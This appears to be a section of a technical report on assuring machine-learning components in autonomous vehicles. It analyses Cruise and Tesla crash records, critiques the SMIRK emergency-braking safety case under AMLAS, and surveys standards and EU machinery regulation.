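Crash records show that a failure can happen outside a laboratory and how serious its consequences are. They can also reveal combinations of factors that a test of one component would miss, such as a hidden body, a wrong map and a rule for clearing the lane. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The components worked as designed, but the design was inadequate for the situation. Road-vehicle standards treat this type of hazard separately from malfunctions.

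The records are much less useful for estimating how often a monitor fails, because a timely warning usually means there is no crash to report. Suppose two monitors each face 10,000 dangerous episodes of poor visibility. The first gives a timely warning in 99% of them, and 9% of the 100 episodes it misses end in a crash. The second gives a timely warning in only half of them, and 0.18% of the 5,000 episodes it misses end in a crash. If every timely warning prevents a crash, the records for each monitor would show the same nine crashes, all without a timely warning.

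The number of crashes is also hard to interpret without the number of miles driven. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode. A fair comparison between FSD and human drivers would also need the mileage in fog, dust and glare, because people may switch FSD on or off when visibility is poor.

NHTSA's investigation of Cruise examined 2,759 company reports, which were not limited to crashes. Of these, 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian and five involved a collision. Dividing five by 1,113 gives a collision rate of about 0.4%, but this is not the risk of a collision each time a car encounters a pedestrian. The rate depends on what Cruise counted as a conflict, and uneventful encounters may never have produced a report.

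Basic facts about a crash can be missing or wrong. Koopman recounts that Cruise's first two crash reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, which the company mentioned only in its 30-day report. An analyst who relied on the early reports would have studied the first impact and missed the car's second movement. On October 13, 2026, a Tesla hit a parked police car at a motorway closure in California. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but Digital Trends notes that investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active at impact.

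Real crashes also have no control condition. Fremont and colleagues could rerun TaxiNet's failures with the true position, but investigators can't rerun a road crash with the glare removed. They can replay the recorded images through updated software, and NHTSA has asked Tesla to assess whether photon-counting would have improved detection in each crash. A replay can show whether the new software would have detected the hazard earlier but, like any open-loop test, it can't fully show what would have happened next.

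Outside researchers usually can't do even that. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and the published version of its report omits much of what it wrote about the software. Koopman advises readers to assume that the company's reports present the most favourable picture possible. The public documents on Tesla include neither the networks nor the monitor's error rates. If Tesla supplied the classification counts that NHTSA requested, investigators could estimate how often the monitor misses fog, glare and dust in the test data. They would still need the timing of each alert to judge whether a driver could have acted on it.

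## A safety case for a pedestrian-detecting emergency brake

The public records on Tesla and Cruise contain little of the companies' own evidence that their cars were safe. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published such evidence in full for SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. They released the code, 185 GB of images, the test results and the safety case, so outsiders can check which claims would still hold if the car's behaviour changed the images it receives.

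### How SMIRK decides to brake

SMIRK uses a radar and a forward-facing camera. When the radar detects an object that the car will reach within four seconds at current speeds, the software passes the latest camera image to YOLOv5s, a neural network that draws boxes around pedestrians. If the network finds one, an autoencoder checks whether the contents of the box resemble its training images, and hand-written rules reject impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the object passes these checks, the car brakes at full force.

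SMIRK uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The compressed version has 1,024 numbers, about 3% of the original size. The autoencoder learned from the training images, so it should rebuild similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the mean squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image exceeds 0.004, the software rejects the object.

At first, Borg and colleagues gave the autoencoder the whole image. This showed promise for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but the background obscured the difference between a pedestrian and, for example, a cone. They now give it only the contents of the box, stretched to a standard shape, and switch it off for objects less than 10 m away, where its results were unreliable.

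The autoencoder runs only after the detector has found a pedestrian, so it can cancel braking but never start it. It reduces "ghost braking", in which the car brakes for something other than a pedestrian, but it can also make the car fail to brake for a real one.

### The six stages of AMLAS

The safety case follows AMLAS, a University of York method that Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) describe in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Each AMLAS stage ends with a written argument that links a claim to its evidence.

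| Stage | What AMLAS requires | What the SMIRK team did |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Decide which safety requirements depend on the learned part | Assigned it two hazards, missed pedestrians and ghost braking |
| Safety requirements | Turn these into measurable requirements | Set limits on misses, false positives, position error and processing time |
| Data | Specify and collect relevant, complete, balanced and accurate data | Scripted 4,928 scenes with a pedestrian and 100 with a simple shape, such as a cone |
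| Training | Train the model and test it internally | Trained the detector and tested it on 139,526 images |
| Verification | Test it on data that had no influence on training | Had separate engineers test it on 208,884 other images |
| Deployment | Test it in the complete system and monitor key assumptions | Ran 38 driving scenarios, plus randomly varied copies, in closed loop |

The intended operating conditions are deliberately narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed.

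AMLAS covers only the learned component, and developers must take the acceptable level of risk from a wider safety analysis. AMLAS focuses on networks trained offline from labelled data, so it suits a module whose weights stay fixed in use.

### Results on single images

The next table gives the main results from the verification stage. A false positive is a predicted box that overlaps too little with a real pedestrian, so some false positives are badly placed boxes around real people.

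| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% or 3% (see below) | 0.13% | 2.3% |

(The first row divides by all images, including some without a pedestrian. Among images with a pedestrian, the detector found 99.9% alone and 98.0% with the autoencoder.)

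The largest position error was 12.8 cm, against a limit of 50 cm. In the driving tests, the slowest image took 52 milliseconds to process, about half the time allowed.

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK with the autoencoder meets all its requirements. However, their written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-image sequences, while they use a limit of 3% in their results without explaining the difference. Under the 1% limit, neither version meets every requirement, because the detector alone has too many false positives and the version with the autoencoder has too many sequences with two or more misses.

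The average miss rate also hides a large difference between pedestrians. The verification images show a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. The autoencoder wrongly rejected 2,762 images in which the detector had found the pedestrian, and 2,546 of these showed the construction worker. The training images contained only two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, so the autoencoder probably rejected him because of his work clothes.

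All of these rejections happened within 50 m. The three people followed the same scripted routes, so about a third of the close-range images should show the worker. His miss rate within 50 m was therefore about 9%, above the 7% limit for pedestrians overall. Another requirement is that the system identify pedestrians whatever their appearance.

### From the claim to its evidence

The top claim in the safety case is that the car brakes if, and only if, it is about to hit a pedestrian. For the "if" part, the argument runs as follows:

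1. The learned component must identify a pedestrian whenever the radar predicts a collision within four seconds.
2. To show this, it must miss pedestrians in no more than 7% of images within 50 m, among other limits.
3. In the verification images, it missed them in 3.2%.
4. The images are adequate evidence because they cover the intended distances, walking speeds and directions, and because the testers did not develop the network.
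5. Driving tests in the simulator show that the complete system brakes.

Policy-induced shift could break this argument in several places, including step 2, which moves from whole encounters to single images. The camera takes ten images per second, so a single miss by the detector delays braking by only a tenth of a second. But SMIRK never rechecks an object that the autoencoder has rejected, so wrongly rejecting a pedestrian once before braking starts can prevent the car from braking for that person at all. The limit on five-image sequences covers repeated misses but does not account for a single rejection being permanent.

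The data in step 4 are another weak point because the team recorded them with the simulated car standing still. A moving camera can blur nearby objects, and hard braking tips a real car's nose down, which changes the view. The mix of distances also differs, because a braking car slows as it approaches the pedestrian and takes more of its images at close range.

Hawkins and colleagues let developers use data from a vehicle that differs from the final one if they record why the data are still valid. In their example, they assume that differences in how the vehicles move do not affect the video. Developers of a closed-loop system need to test that assumption separately.

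A change to the braking rule could invalidate the safety argument even if the network and its results on single images stayed the same. Suppose engineers reduced the four-second threshold to two seconds to avoid braking for people about to step clear. At 15 m/s, SMIRK would then first check a stationary pedestrian at 30 m instead of 60 m. All the autoencoder's wrong rejections of pedestrians happened within 50 m, so the first check would move into the range where they occur.

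AMLAS requires developers to repeat the deployment stage when they update the learned component. A new braking rule leaves that component unchanged, so a team could overlook the need for new tests. To prevent this, engineers could record the four-second rule as an assumption of the safety case.

### What the driving tests cover

The driving tests run in closed loop, with SMIRK controlling the brakes. Borg and colleagues chose 25 pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 combinations of position, distance, appearance, speed and direction. They aimed to include every pair of values, but 25 scenarios cannot cover the 30 possible pairings of six appearances with five directions. For example, the child never moves straight towards the car. SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. It also braked in the 25 copies of these scenarios with randomly varied numerical values, and it never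 braked for a simple shape.

In one collision, a pedestrian 20 m away ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, and the car hit them at 15.99 m/s. If the car had started braking at 20 m with a typical emergency deceleration of 8 m/s², it would have slowed to below 4 m/s. The paper reports no delay between the radar's warning and the braking command. The radar may have warned late, or the brakes may have responded slowly, but the reported delay would include neither.

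These tests partly address the gap between single images and whole encounters, because they record whether the car braked in each run. They also partly address the use of data from a stationary car, since the test car moves and brakes. But they use the same simulator as the training data, so they would miss any effect of motion that the simulator does not reproduce. They do not cover later changes to the braking rule, although the public scripts would make the tests easy to repeat.

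There are also too few runs to reliably reveal the problem with the construction worker. He appears in four scenarios and their four varied copies, and SMIRK braked each time. If it wrongly rejected him in 9% of encounters and the runs were independent, all eight would still succeed about 47% of the time. A better test would use many runs for each person, at speeds that put the first check at different distances.

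Hawkins and colleagues also suggest testing by "shadow deployment", in which the new system runs on a real vehicle while an established one stays in control. This would expose SMIRK to real roads and weather, but the established system would determine which views SMIRK receives, so the test would still be open-loop.

### Voluntary standards and guidance

ISO 21448, published in 2022, addresses hazards that arise even when every part of a vehicle works as designed, as in the Cruise crash. Borg and colleagues, who worked from a draft, describe a process in which developers look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, test the known ones, and search for unknown ones. They estimate how likely the car is to meet any that remain. If the risk is too high, they change the system and repeat the process. The published standard also covers monitoring once vehicles are in use.

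ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) applies to AI in mass-produced road vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification", which is less formal than a full standard. ISO's summary of the draft describes a framework for development and deployment that covers data quality, measures to control failures, testing, and the evidence for a safety argument. In February 2026, ISO marked the document for revision.

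UL 4600, an American standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, centers on a safety case for vehicles that drive without human supervision. Developers must define indicators that show, during use, whether the claims in the safety case still hold, and must update the case when a claim no longer holds.

EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, suggests questions that regulators should ask about an AI system. The questions cover the limits of the system's operating conditions and how its operator will detect worsening performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour after deployment. EASA also expects developers to control changes to the system's configuration.

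EASA published draft specifications in November 2025 and a proposed third issue of its AI guidance in June 2026. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to specific areas of aviation. The drafts are not binding, but they could lead to binding rules for systems like TaxiNet.

### Binding law

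The EU Machinery Regulation is binding and applies from January 20, 2027, when it replaces the Machinery Directive, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly note. It covers machines such as industrial robots but not ordinary cars, so it is more relevant to the robot arms described earlier than to SMIRK.

Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but six high-risk categories need an outside assessor. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), these include safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. The phrase more naturally describes a system that keeps learning than a frozen one, so whether it covers frozen modules is open to dispute.

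The regulation requires machines with self-evolving control systems to stay within their defined task and movement space. It also requires software-based safety systems to record data about their safety decisions and keep that data available for a year. A company that makes a substantial modification to a machine after sale takes on the manufacturer's duties. Changing a mobile robot's braking rule could count as a substantial modification if the manufacturer had not planned for the change and it created a new hazard or increased a risk.

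*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended these rules in July 2026. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery will now come under the Machinery Regulation instead of the EU AI Act. In *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out*, the testing company Intertek expects the European Commission to introduce these requirements through more detailed rules called delegated acts. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) says manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act until machinery-specific ones are available.

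### Do the rules name policy-induced shift?

None of the requirements above mentions distribution shift caused by a system's own actions. Engineers could treat it as a triggering condition under ISO 21448 or as a change in the data under EASA's guidance, but they would have to recognise the problem themselves.

The AI Act comes closer. EASA's slides on its draft specifications reproduce a passage from it about checking data for bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". The passage describes a feedback loop, but it concerns bias that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights, rather than a camera moving to unfamiliar views. Another part of the Act mentions "feedback loops" only for systems that continue to learn after sale, which excludes frozen modules.

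A related problem arises in reinforcement learning, where the reward affects which states the agent explores and therefore which data it learns from. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), which adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning, leaves this overlap between the data and training stages to future work.

### Can a safety case earn confidence?

The main criticism of safety cases is that they can express more confidence than the evidence justifies. The people who write them usually want the system approved, so they may look harder for supporting evidence than for problems. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. An official inquiry found that its safety case had become a paperwork exercise, undermined by a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway.

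SMIRK shows a milder form of the problem. The limit on repeated misses changed from 1% to 3%, and the verification report then listed all requirements as met. Borg and colleagues also removed most of the information about which partner did what, because the companies feared liability. They accept that this weakens the study's validity. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) recognise a broader gap between the assurance available for autonomous AI systems and for conventional safety-critical ones, and propose extending the usual methods to reduce it.

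SMIRK's independent review included separate testers, two formal inspections of its documents, and peer review, but the discrepancy in the limits still reached publication. Any reader can find it in the published tables, along with the high miss rate for the construction worker. A confidential safety case would not allow this, so independent reviewers need access to the underlying results as well as the argument.

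Field monitoring can test whether the claims hold for the views that the system's own behaviour produces. SMIRK's developers warn against using it in a real vehicle. A similar product could record each time the driver braked hard for an object that the autoencoder had rejected, and reviewers could check the images for pedestrians. If there were no wrong rejections in about 300 independent encounters with pedestrians, engineers could be 95% confident that the wrong-rejection rate was below 1% under those conditions. They would need to restart the count after any change to the braking rule.
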